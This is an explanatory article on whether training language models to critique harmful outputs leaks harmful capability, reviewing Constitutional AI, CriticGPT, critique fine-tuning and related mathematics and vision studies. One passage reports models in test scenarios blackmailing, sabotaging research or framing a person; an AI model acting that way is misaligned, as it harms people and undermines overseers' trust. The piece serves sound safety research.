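# Capability leakage from training models to analyse their own harmful outputs

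## What critique training is and what would count as a leak

Capability leakage is a rise in a language model's ability to produce harmful content, caused by training meant to make the model analyse or avoid such content. In critique training, developers teach a model to write or judge critiques, which are written analyses of what is wrong with an output, often one of the model's own. Developers want models to have this skill largely for safety reasons. The question is whether learning to say exactly what is wrong with a harmful answer also teaches a model something about writing a more harmful one.

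*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then tell the model to identify what is harmful about its answer. It writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades that person's privacy and may be illegal. The critique does not mention that the app is fictitious, which would have been more useful to someone trying to hack the wifi. Much of the argument about leakage depends on this difference between harm-focused critiques (who gets hurt, how badly, which rule the answer breaks) and effectiveness-focused ones (whether the harmful advice would work, and what it lacks).

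### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Most of its knowledge comes from this stage, including whatever the text contained about poisons or breaking into computers. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, which changes how it responds.

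In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict them, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Refusal training uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make the model decline harmful requests. It changes how the model responds to those requests, which is separate from what it is able to do.

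### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

The wifi example comes from an attempt at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to train a harmless assistant without any human labels marking answers as harmful. In place of labels the researchers wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. They started from a model that had learned only to be helpful, and whose answers to bad requests were therefore often bad. The first stage went like this:

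1. The researchers gave the helpful model a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour and sampled an answer. They had 182,831 such prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest.
2. They picked a principle at random and told the model to critique its answer in that light.
3. They told the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the wifi case the new version calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble.
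4. They repeated the critique and the rewrite, drawing a principle afresh each time, until they had four revisions for every prompt.
5. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts paired with the revised answers, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the result would stay useful.

The supervised stage of Constitutional AI trains the model on revised answers, but not on the critiques or the harmful first drafts. It is therefore not critique training in the strict sense, although it is an obvious place to look for an example. Any leak would have to come from the revisions, and a revision that advises someone not to hack their neighbour, for example, contains very little information about hacking.

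The second stage used reinforcement learning. A model read a prompt, two candidate answers and a principle, and picked the less harmful answer. A preference model learned from those picks and then supplied the reward. A model therefore judged harmful text in this stage, but the assistant being trained received only a score.

Bai and colleagues found that writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful than asking for a revision directly, but made little difference for large models. The critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated. The researchers kept the critique step anyway, partly because it gave some view of the model's reasoning.

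### Why developers want detailed critiques

The stronger reason for teaching models to write good critiques is to help the people who check the models' work. RLHF depends on human raters, who miss more flaws as tasks get harder, and a model can then learn to produce answers that merely look good. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

In an early OpenAI study of critique training, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on human-written critiques of summaries. They then had labellers look for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. Labellers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In a harder test, the writer of each summary had planted a flaw that was meant to be difficult to spot. Labellers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques.

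Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the critic would have access to any mistake the writer "knows about". If what the model learns as a writer is available to it as a critic, what it learns as a critic may also be available when it writes. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, although this beat rewriting without a critique only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the best. A model could presumably improve a harmful text in the same way, given a critique aimed at making the text more effective.

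They also compared how well a model could tell good summaries from poor ones with how well it could name what was wrong. On summaries, the ability to name flaws lagged behind the ability to judge quality, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. Models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they did not include in their critiques. Critique training may therefore work partly by getting models to use knowledge they already have, so better critiques do not necessarily mean that a model has learned new facts.

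Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code and added reinforcement learning. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would score well. This is critique training in the full sense because the training rewards the critique itself.

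Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on inserted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times the pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs. The skill also carried over to tasks other than code. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers working without critiques marked down only 6%. However, CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did.

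The CriticGPT researchers noted that strong bug detection could help attackers find weaknesses they would otherwise miss. They did not believe CriticGPT was good enough to change the balance in cybersecurity, but they reported no measurement to support this judgement. The judgement also concerns what an attacker could do with the critiques. The study did not examine whether the training had made the model itself better at writing an attack.

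### What developers do now

Both patterns survive in current practice. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses a much longer constitution to write training data for its successors, including model answers and rankings of possible answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one such pipeline. Claude drafts a reply to a user who faces an ethical dilemma, reviews the whole exchange against the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrites the reply for use in training, much as in 2022. But the review now matters a great deal. The researchers tested the resulting models in scenarios where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model trained without the final rewrite misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with about 1% for the model trained with it.

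Other methods train the critique itself. *EnGRICH* (2026) works with generative reward models, which write a critique comparing two answers before they choose one. A separate model checks each critique against one to five key points that a sound comparison should cover. In Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys, a model writes its own principles and critiques for each task, and reinforcement learning improves the judgements that follow from them. Deliberative alignment makes the analysis part of the assistant's own reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it as training the model to work out which safety policies apply to a request and to reason over them before it answers.

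A critic that only supplies scores need not be released, so whatever it has learned about harm can stay with the developer. The leak becomes a practical concern when the critic and the released assistant are the same model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for instance, ranked its own answers against written criteria during reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the training of GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and adds that developers often document these practices only in part. Outsiders can't easily tell how many released models have trained on detailed critiques of harmful text.

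### Knowledge, ability and willingness

If such a model is more dangerous after critique training, its hazardous knowledge, its ability or its willingness could have changed. Hazardous knowledge is the stored facts and procedures that would help someone cause serious harm. Ability is how good the model's harmful output is when it tries and does not refuse. Willingness is how often it complies with harmful requests.

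Developers can target a model's knowledge more or less separately from its abilities. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a way to confine dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both benign and harmful uses) to parts of a model that developers can switch on or off. The form of the training text also matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that ordinary documents taught a model the contents of the constitution better than chat transcripts with the same information. If the same is true of hazardous facts, critiques in chat form would teach new knowledge fairly poorly, and a leak would more likely be a gain in ability. This is a guess based on a test of one benign subject.

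A model's willingness to help with harmful requests can change even when its training contains no harmful material. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, a model trained purely for helpfulness scored worse on harmlessness late in training, probably because it had become more willing to help with dangerous tasks. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning made a model markedly more compliant with harmful requests.

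The table takes fraudulent messages as its example and shows how each of the three could change alone.

| What happens during critique training | Hazardous knowledge | Ability | Willingness | Capability leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A critique mentions a bank security check that the model had no record of, but the model's scam messages get no better for now | Rises | Same | Same | Yes |
| After criticising many clumsy scam messages, the model writes more convincing ones from facts it already had | Same | Rises | Same | Yes |
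| The model writes the same scam messages as before and refuses less often | Same | Same | Rises | No |
| The model explains more clearly how scams hurt people | Same | Same | Same | No |

The new fact in the first row counts as leakage even though no output has improved yet, because a better prompt or a later round of training can make use of it. A model that has only become more likely to comply produces nothing it couldn't produce before. That can still do a lot of damage, and for an ordinary user it may matter more than a small gain in ability. But developers can counter it with more refusal training or an external filter, whereas added knowledge or ability remains available to anyone who gets past the refusals.

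The distinction between the second and third rows is not always clear. Someone skilled might have got the better scam message from the original model through careful prompting or a little fine-tuning, which researchers call elicitation. In that case, critique training has given casual users a new capability but added very little for experts.

Ability and willingness are easy to confuse because a single score can combine them. For example, a test might rate harmful answers from 0 to 1 and give every refusal a 0. A model that complies with 10% of requests, with answers averaging 0.6, scores 0.06 overall. If training raises compliance to 40% without changing the quality of the answers, the score quadruples to 0.24, even though the model is no better at causing harm.

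A direct test of leakage would therefore train a model on critiques of harmful outputs, stop it from refusing, and compare its harmful output with that of a matched model trained without the critiques. No published study appears to have done this, so the argument has to rely on related evidence. The first question is what a model could learn from a critique. The second is whether learning to judge answers makes a model better at producing them in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can safely measure both.

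## What a critique can add to the model that learns to write it

Suppose someone asks a model for a recipe for a sponge cake that will sink in the middle, to slip into a neighbour's recipe box before the village show. The model writes an ordinary recipe but adds an instruction to open the oven door five minutes before the end. A critic then comments on the recipe. The harm is trivial, so the example is safe to give in full, but it has the same parts as a serious one: a request x, an output y and a critique c. What a model learns from them depends on which part it has to predict, who wrote the critique and what the critique contains.

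### Which words carry the loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the text it was supposed to produce. In critique training the loss is −log P(c | x, y), where P(c | x, y) is the probability the model gives to the critique c after reading the request x and the output y. With base-2 logarithms the loss is in bits, so a critique with a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used this loss to train mathematics models on critiques written by GPT-4o.

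The same example could serve for other kinds of training:

- Training on a revision r has the loss −log P(r | x). The model becomes more likely to answer the request with an honest recipe or a refusal.
- Training on the harmful output has the loss −log P(y | x). The model becomes more likely to write the sabotaged recipe.
- Training on the harmful output with the critique placed before it has the loss −log P(y | x, c). The model learns what sort of recipe goes with what sort of criticism.

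Critique training doesn't directly train the model to write y, which the model only reads, but it does apply loss to every token of the critique. A critique that repeats the oven-door trick therefore trains the model to write about the trick, including any improvements the critique makes to it.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the third loss in that list. The model trains on outputs paired with all sorts of feedback. A user then supplies glowing feedback in advance, and the model writes an output to match. In the ideal case,

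P(y | x, good feedback) ∝ P(y | x) × P(good feedback | x, y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how likely the model was to write the output anyway. The second is how likely the output is to earn the feedback, which is what a critic learns to predict. If "good feedback" means "this would really sink a cake", someone with an accurate critic could have a model write a hundred recipes and keep the one with the best verdict. Critique training doesn't do this selecting by itself, but it supplies the judge that the selecting needs.

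### Where new information can come from

If a model wrote a recipe itself, it could already produce everything in that recipe, at least occasionally. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) state the general rule in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model improving by judging its own work cannot create information it did not already have. New facts have to come from outside, through a stronger model's critique, a person's correction, or a reward that depends on the world, such as whether a cake made from the recipe sank.

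How much information feedback can add to a model depends heavily on its form. A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit on average, so 10,000 verdicts carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text. If a teacher instead writes 10,000 critiques of 200 tokens each, the model trains on two million tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts typical training text at about one bit per token. At that rate, the critiques would carry roughly two million bits, 200 times the verdicts' maximum.

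Thinking Machines estimates that a model learns about one bit per attempt in common forms of reinforcement learning, which give a single reward at the end of each attempt. In one of its experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it could learn at most about 320,000 bits. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Each update to the model combines an attempt with its reward, and because the attempt came from the model, only the reward can add information about what the trainers are looking for.

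Developers therefore have a reason to prefer written feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways of using it. In one, the model learns to predict the feedback as an extra task, which amounts to critique training alongside reinforcement learning. In the other, the model reads the feedback, tries again, and is then trained to produce the second attempt on its first try. The second method can train facts from the critique directly into the model's answers.

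Two million bits is an upper limit, though, and much of it is only phrasing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to separate the useful part. They add up the bits the model needs to predict each training example on first seeing it, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples. The difference measures the learning that carries over to new cases. If the training labels are random, the first total can be large, but the difference is still about zero. Critiques that a model writes for itself are partly like random labels. Their loss isn't zero, because the model could have worded them differently, but the choice of wording holds no information about cakes.

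The *Critique Fine-Tuning* experiments suggest which source matters most. A Qwen mathematics model trained on critiques of its own solutions averaged 55.1% on six benchmarks, close to the 57.1% it reached with critiques of solutions from a dataset. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini, the average was 52.0%. The quality of the critic mattered more than the origin of the solutions, as expected if the new information came from the critique. But about 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques that Wang and colleagues checked by hand contained mistakes, so the model is unlikely to have gained so much just by storing each critique as a fact.

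The rule that a model's own text can teach it nothing new also has an exception. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best chess move in every position from the rules alone, but a real player can learn a lot from a worked analysis. Similarly, a model that reasons at length before writing a critique might combine facts about batter that it had never put together and work out that the oven-door instruction comes too late. After training on that critique, it could state the conclusion immediately.

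### Why a few bits can be enough

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a Qwen model's score on a set of school-level word problems from 76% to 91% by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes in total. So few bytes can't hold much new mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. Qwen models also needed smaller updates than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining had included similar problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to absorb every detail of an example, relevant or not, whereas a reward isolates the relevant details.

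Donoway and colleagues explain how so little information can have such a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might correctly answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer the user wants, and the model can then use all its existing skill at arithmetic. Critiques can have the same effect. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, found that critiques of many solutions to a single problem were enough to improve a model's reasoning, even though one problem contains very little mathematics.

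A small signal can also make a model more reliable. Suppose one in twenty of its sabotaged recipes would work, and it can tell which one. Training could then teach it to write a working recipe on the first try, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. Sharpening is a form of elicitation and adds no information, so it mainly helps casual users.

Sharpening needs a judge that is better than the writer, and one is not always available. When Wang and colleagues had models criticise and refine their own solutions, the refined solutions were worse than direct answers, because the models missed errors and objected to correct steps. Critique training is one way to improve the judge.

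*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly divides post-training by its effect. Good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do. A limit on bits therefore limits new hazardous knowledge, but it gives much less protection if the model already has the knowledge and uses it poorly.

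### Four critiques of one recipe

The critic of the sabotaged recipe could say more or less about how the sabotage works.

| Type of critique | Example | What it adds about sinking a cake |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Harmful." | One bit at most |
| Harm-focused | "This would humiliate the neighbour in front of the whole village, and it is dishonest." | Little more than the label |
| Names the dangerous element | "The instruction to open the oven door is there to make the cake sink." | Which step matters |
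| Effectiveness-focused | "The sponge has already set by then. The door has to open in the first ten minutes." | Why the plan fails, and what would work |

The leak should grow from the top of this table to the bottom, and it depends little on the critique's length. Adding a page about the neighbour's feelings to the harm-focused critique would give the model no more information about ovens. Naming the dangerous step adds only a little information, 4 bits if the recipe has 16 instructions. But those 4 bits could help a model that had mixed one working trick with several useless ones, because they show it which to keep.

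Unlike the other three types, the effectiveness-focused critique contains the information needed to improve the harmful output. Changing one line of the recipe is enough to use it. If a stronger teacher wrote the critique, the model may learn a new fact. If the model wrote the critique itself, sharpening is more likely, because it already knew about setting times but had failed to apply them. No published experiment seems to have compared the four types, so the ordering is a prediction.

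### Pointing away from harm

Mathematics critiques are mostly effectiveness-focused. They identify the wrong step and often suggest a better one, so whatever the model learns from them points towards a correct solution. Benchmarks reward correct solutions, which helps to explain why critique training improves mathematics scores. A harm-focused critique points away from the harmful answer, towards any of several alternatives. If the answer was a recipe for ruining a neighbour's sponge cake, the alternatives include an honest recipe, a refusal, or advice to enter the show with a better cake. Learning that it is unkind to ruin the cake does not help anyone do it. Gains in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that harm-focused critiques leak capability.

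This difference shrinks when the critic has to explain what makes the text dangerous. "Opening the oven door early makes a sponge collapse" is both a warning and an instruction for ruining one. If a critic flags the steps that would do damage and no others, its flags show which parts of the plan would work.

Even a severity score can leak this knowledge. The recipe as written would produce a good cake, so an accurate critic should rate the harm as low. If the recipe had the oven door opened in the tenth minute instead, the rating should go up. A model that learns to predict such ratings has to learn something about when a sponge sets, even if no critique mentions it. If the critic judged only the intention behind the request, it would rate both recipes the same, and the model would learn nothing about baking from its ratings. How much a critique leaks therefore depends less on its wording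 than on whether its verdict changes when the plan becomes more likely to work.

Disapproval may not keep a model from learning the content either. The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes models trained on documents that contained false claims and warnings that the claims were false. After reading that Ed Sheeran had won a 100-metre gold medal, and that this was untrue, models still expected him to beat a fast amateur by a wide margin. Repeating the warning did not solve the problem. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, still left an average belief rate of 39.9% across six claims. The effect extended to documents written as warnings to the model. A critique that quotes a dangerous detail to condemn it could therefore teach the detail. The risk should be lower when the detail appears in y but not in the critique.

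### Training on harmful text marked as bad

Researchers have tried for some years to let models learn from bad text without imitating it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence of the pretraining text, based on a toxicity classifier's score. They then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The models were tiny by later standards, with 124 million parameters.

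Such a marker works like a one-word critique placed before the text, so the loss resembles −log P(y | x, c). The bad sentences still contribute to the loss, so the model learns to write them after the "bad" marker. Korbak and colleagues also had another model search for prompts that would elicit toxic text. Toxicity scores rose throughout ten rounds of this search without levelling off, but stayed well below those of the ordinary model.

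Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Safety Pretraining* with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a warning tag at points throughout unsafe passages and added new text based on harmful web pages. This text explained the risks, showed an assistant refusing, or gave moral lessons about why a request was wrong. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded.

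| Pretraining | Attack success rate after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

The attack success rate was about 30% when the tags appeared only in later fine-tuning. The moral lessons resemble harm-focused critiques, and they made the model safer by this measure. But attack success rate mainly reflects willingness, so we can infer little about the models' ability from the drop.

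Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) object in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that training on marked harmful text still teaches a model to write it, which attackers can exploit, especially if they have the model's weights. Their alternative, SLUNG, leaves the harmful words in the training text but removes the loss from them. The model is trained to predict only the harmless words, but it has to read the harmful ones to do so. This is very close to training on a critique alone.

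They tested the method on a one-billion-parameter model, using about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents. Compared with ordinary training on the same documents, the method made the model's own writing much less toxic and let a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations tell toxic comments from harmless ones more accurately. For toxicity, at least, a model can get better at recognising something without becoming much more inclined to produce it. This may not hold for harmful outputs that require special knowledge, because insults are mostly a matter of tone and require none.

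A second experiment tested knowledge more directly. The researchers trained the model on facts about invented authors but excluded the authors' names from the loss. Afterwards, the model used a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training, often writing "he" or "she" instead. It still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, up from 3.5% before training and not far below the 28.2% after ordinary training. The test covered only what the model wrote by default, so a determined user might still have extracted the names. The model learned the facts because the loss included the words that stated them. In critique training, the loss applies to the critic's words, so the model is more likely to learn the critic's remark that the oven door should open earlier than the failed instruction in the recipe.

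## Evidence from mathematics and vision that learning to judge improves producing

Mathematics is a good subject for testing whether learning to judge improves producing, because answers are right or wrong and refusals are not a factor. If a model solves more problems after practising only on judging solutions, some of what it learned as a judge must have carried over. Since 2025, several groups have run such experiments to build better reasoning models. They did not study harm, but their results are some of the most direct evidence available.

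### Training on written critiques

The largest gains come from *Critique Fine-Tuning*. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection gathered from educational and quiz websites, about two-thirds of it mathematics. GPT-4o explained what was right or wrong with each answer and judged about 56% of them correct. The researchers then fine-tuned three models with seven billion parameters each (7B) on these critiques. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the models on answers alone, using either the original answers, a set that GPT-4o had judged correct, or new answers that GPT-4o wrote to the same questions. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six benchmarks that range from school word problems to olympiad questions.

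| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques GPT-4o wrote | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.3 points, while training on GPT-4o's answers alone raised it by 12.6. About two-thirds of the gain could therefore come from training on a stronger model's work on these questions, in any form. The other 6.7 points are a fairer estimate of what the critiques added. The same subtraction gives 3.5 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B and 11.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, which did not improve at all when trained on GPT-4o's answers.

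Critiques also tend to be longer than answers, which gives a model more text to learn from. When trained only on critiques about as long as ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.2%, 4.8 points more than when trained on GPT-4o's answers.

The test that used critiques of the model's own solutions (55.1%) comes closest to a developer training a model to analyse its own outputs, although GPT-4o still provided the judgement.

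The researchers picked the best version of each model by its score on 500 problems from MATH, which is also one of the six benchmarks. This probably inflates the results a little, but it can't explain a rise from 16.1% to 41.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Scores did not improve on the school word problems of GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B already scored above 90%. A further round of training on 50,000 ordinary worked solutions undid part of the benefit, lowering the model's average from 57.1% to 51.6%.

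### Training on verdicts alone

A written critique of a mathematical solution usually contains some mathematics, so it's hard to separate learning to judge from learning the subject. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used neither a stronger model nor written critiques. They worked with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

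Each model attempted problems from a set of about 17,000, and a program checked its final answers. The model then received a problem and one of its own attempts, reasoned about it, and stated whether the attempt was correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct verdicts. Half the attempts in each batch were correct, so a model could not do well by calling every attempt correct. Other copies trained in the usual way, with a reward for each correct solution.

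Across six benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 38.4% after learning to judge and 38.9% after learning to solve. The two smaller models scored higher after learning to judge, with the 3B model averaging 29.5% rather than 28.5% and the 1.5B model 21.7% rather than 20.2%. The models that had learned to judge also wrote much shorter solutions. The 7B model used an average of 1,152 tokens after learning to judge, compared with 4,458 after learning to solve.

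However, matching ordinary training means little if ordinary training didn't help, and Chen and colleagues give no benchmark average for the 7B model before training. They do give scores from before training for the 1.5B model, based on its most common answer across 32 attempts at each problem.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
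| OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
| Minerva | 14.3 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

On average, learning to judge added 2.1 points to the small model's score, and learning to solve added 0.3. Judging therefore helped, but the method it outperformed had hardly worked. The 7B model's 38.4% could represent a larger gain than the small model's or no gain at all.

The researchers also tested the reverse, whether learning to solve improves judging, by asking the models to judge another model's solutions. Training on solving changed judging accuracy by +0.4 points for the 1.5B model, −4.6 for the 3B and +4.4 for the 7B. Training on judging improved it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. They conclude that learning to solve does not bring a matching improvement in judging. This is clear for the two smaller models, but the 7B model judged almost as well after learning to solve (68.8%)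 as after learning to judge (69.5%).

Chen and colleagues think learning to give verdicts helped the models solve problems by making them better at noticing their own mistakes as they worked. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each version of the 7B model to continue them. The version trained to judge recovered much more often than the untrained one, while training on solving made little difference. This looks like sharpening, because catching a mistake partway through requires no new mathematics.

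Developers can also combine the two kinds of training. Alternating between solving and judging gave the 7B model its best average, 40.3%.

A trained critic can also raise scores without becoming better at the task itself. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when its feedback helped a separate, unchanging model correct a program. The success rate on a set of competition programming problems rose from 7.88% to 11.76% after one round of criticism, and to 15.15% after three. The other model wrote the programs, so these figures do not measure how well the critic could program.

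Xie and colleagues also found that a critic can become more accurate in its judgements without giving more useful advice. An early stage of supervised training made their critic considerably better at telling working programs from broken ones, but revisions based on its critiques succeeded no more often than revisions based on the untrained model's critiques. The advice became more useful only after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful corrections.

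### Choosing between answers about images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. (This Wang is not the lead author of *Critique Fine-Tuning*.) Their training set had 40,000 comparisons, each with an image, a question, two answers from other models and a label for the better answer. They removed the GPT-written explanations that came with the data, so the model had to reason for itself and choose an answer. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on matching the label and one-tenth on following a required format.

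The abstract reports an average relative gain of 5.7% over the starting model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on 26 benchmarks. In absolute terms, the average rose 3.1 points, from 54.28 to 57.38. This average leaves out two of the 26 benchmarks, which test operating a computer, and includes two that test judging, the skill that the training targeted. On the other 22, the gain was still about three points.

The comparison with ordinary training is more informative here because the untrained score is known. ThinkLite-VL, which started from the same Qwen model and trained on 70,000 questions with correct answers, averaged 56.7 on those 22 benchmarks. The model trained only on comparisons averaged 56.4. But ThinkLite-VL's score on the two judging benchmarks fell from 61.3 to 57.2. As with the smaller mathematics models, learning to judge improved producing more than the reverse.

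The researchers repeated the training with two other model families. Two versions of MiMo-VL improved by 1.3 and 1.7 points, or by about one point excluding the judging benchmarks. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision improved by 1.2 points on 20 benchmarks, none of which tested judging.

The Qwen model's judging and answering improved together for about 200 steps of training. Its answering then peaked around step 350 and began to decline. So even in the experiment with the best evidence of a link, more practice at judging did not keep improving the answers.

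The researchers also tried training on the discarded explanations, which is closer to *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on 113,000 judgements with GPT's explanations attached, and its overall average stayed between 54.0 and 54.4, almost exactly where it had started. The results may differ because a critique of a mathematical solution often works through the problem, whereas GPT's explanations assessed each pair of answers against five fixed criteria. If so, written critiques help a model produce better answers mainly when they include some of the work of producing an answer.

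### Recognising facts and recalling them

Harmful ability often depends on facts as well as reasoning. Someone who wants to sabotage a sponge cake has to know when a sponge sets, and careful thought won't help much without that knowledge. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) examines how models learn to state and check facts.

The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They trained eight models from four families on these sentences. During training, they asked each model to name the cure for a disease and, separately, to say whether a particular substance was the cure. All the models learned to check the facts before they could state them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the old ones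 collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly.

Large commercial models show the same pattern. GPT 5.4 could give the final score of a basketball game from around 2013 only half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Unlike in mathematics, reasoning for longer made no meaningful difference to how often it recalled the facts.

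A critic may therefore be able to judge a harmful plan that depends on facts it couldn't have supplied. This is mildly reassuring, because skill at judging harmful text doesn't by itself show equal skill at writing it. But the models in the study were trained only on plain statements, so we don't know whether practice at checking facts improves recall.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones, for example a different cure for the same disease. The models soon gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but still accepted the old answer as correct when asked to check it. Text that states a correction can therefore change what a model writes even while the model still judges the old answer correct. A critique that gives the right moment to open the oven door is much closer to this training than a verdict that the recipe would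 fail.

### Format, random rewards and what survives them

A model can score higher after training because it has learned how to lay out an answer. The models in *Critique Fine-Tuning* had no earlier instruction training, so they had plenty to learn about layout. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that putting questions into the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen base models. In their follow-up study with critiques of a single problem, Wang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 27.3% to 42.2%. But other researchers had measured the base model at 32.2% in a more careful evaluation, which cuts the gain from 14.9 points to 10.0.

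*LLaVA-Critic-R1* tested the effect of format by training a copy of the model with a reward only for format, regardless of which answer it preferred. The copy's overall average rose by just 0.4 points, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Format training produced about half of the full gain on reasoning about images and video. On perception tests it made the model slightly worse, while training on the comparisons improved it by 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues think comparing answers taught the model to look at images more carefully, since many of the worse answers described things that weren't there.

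Random rewards raise a more serious doubt. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The effect also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama.

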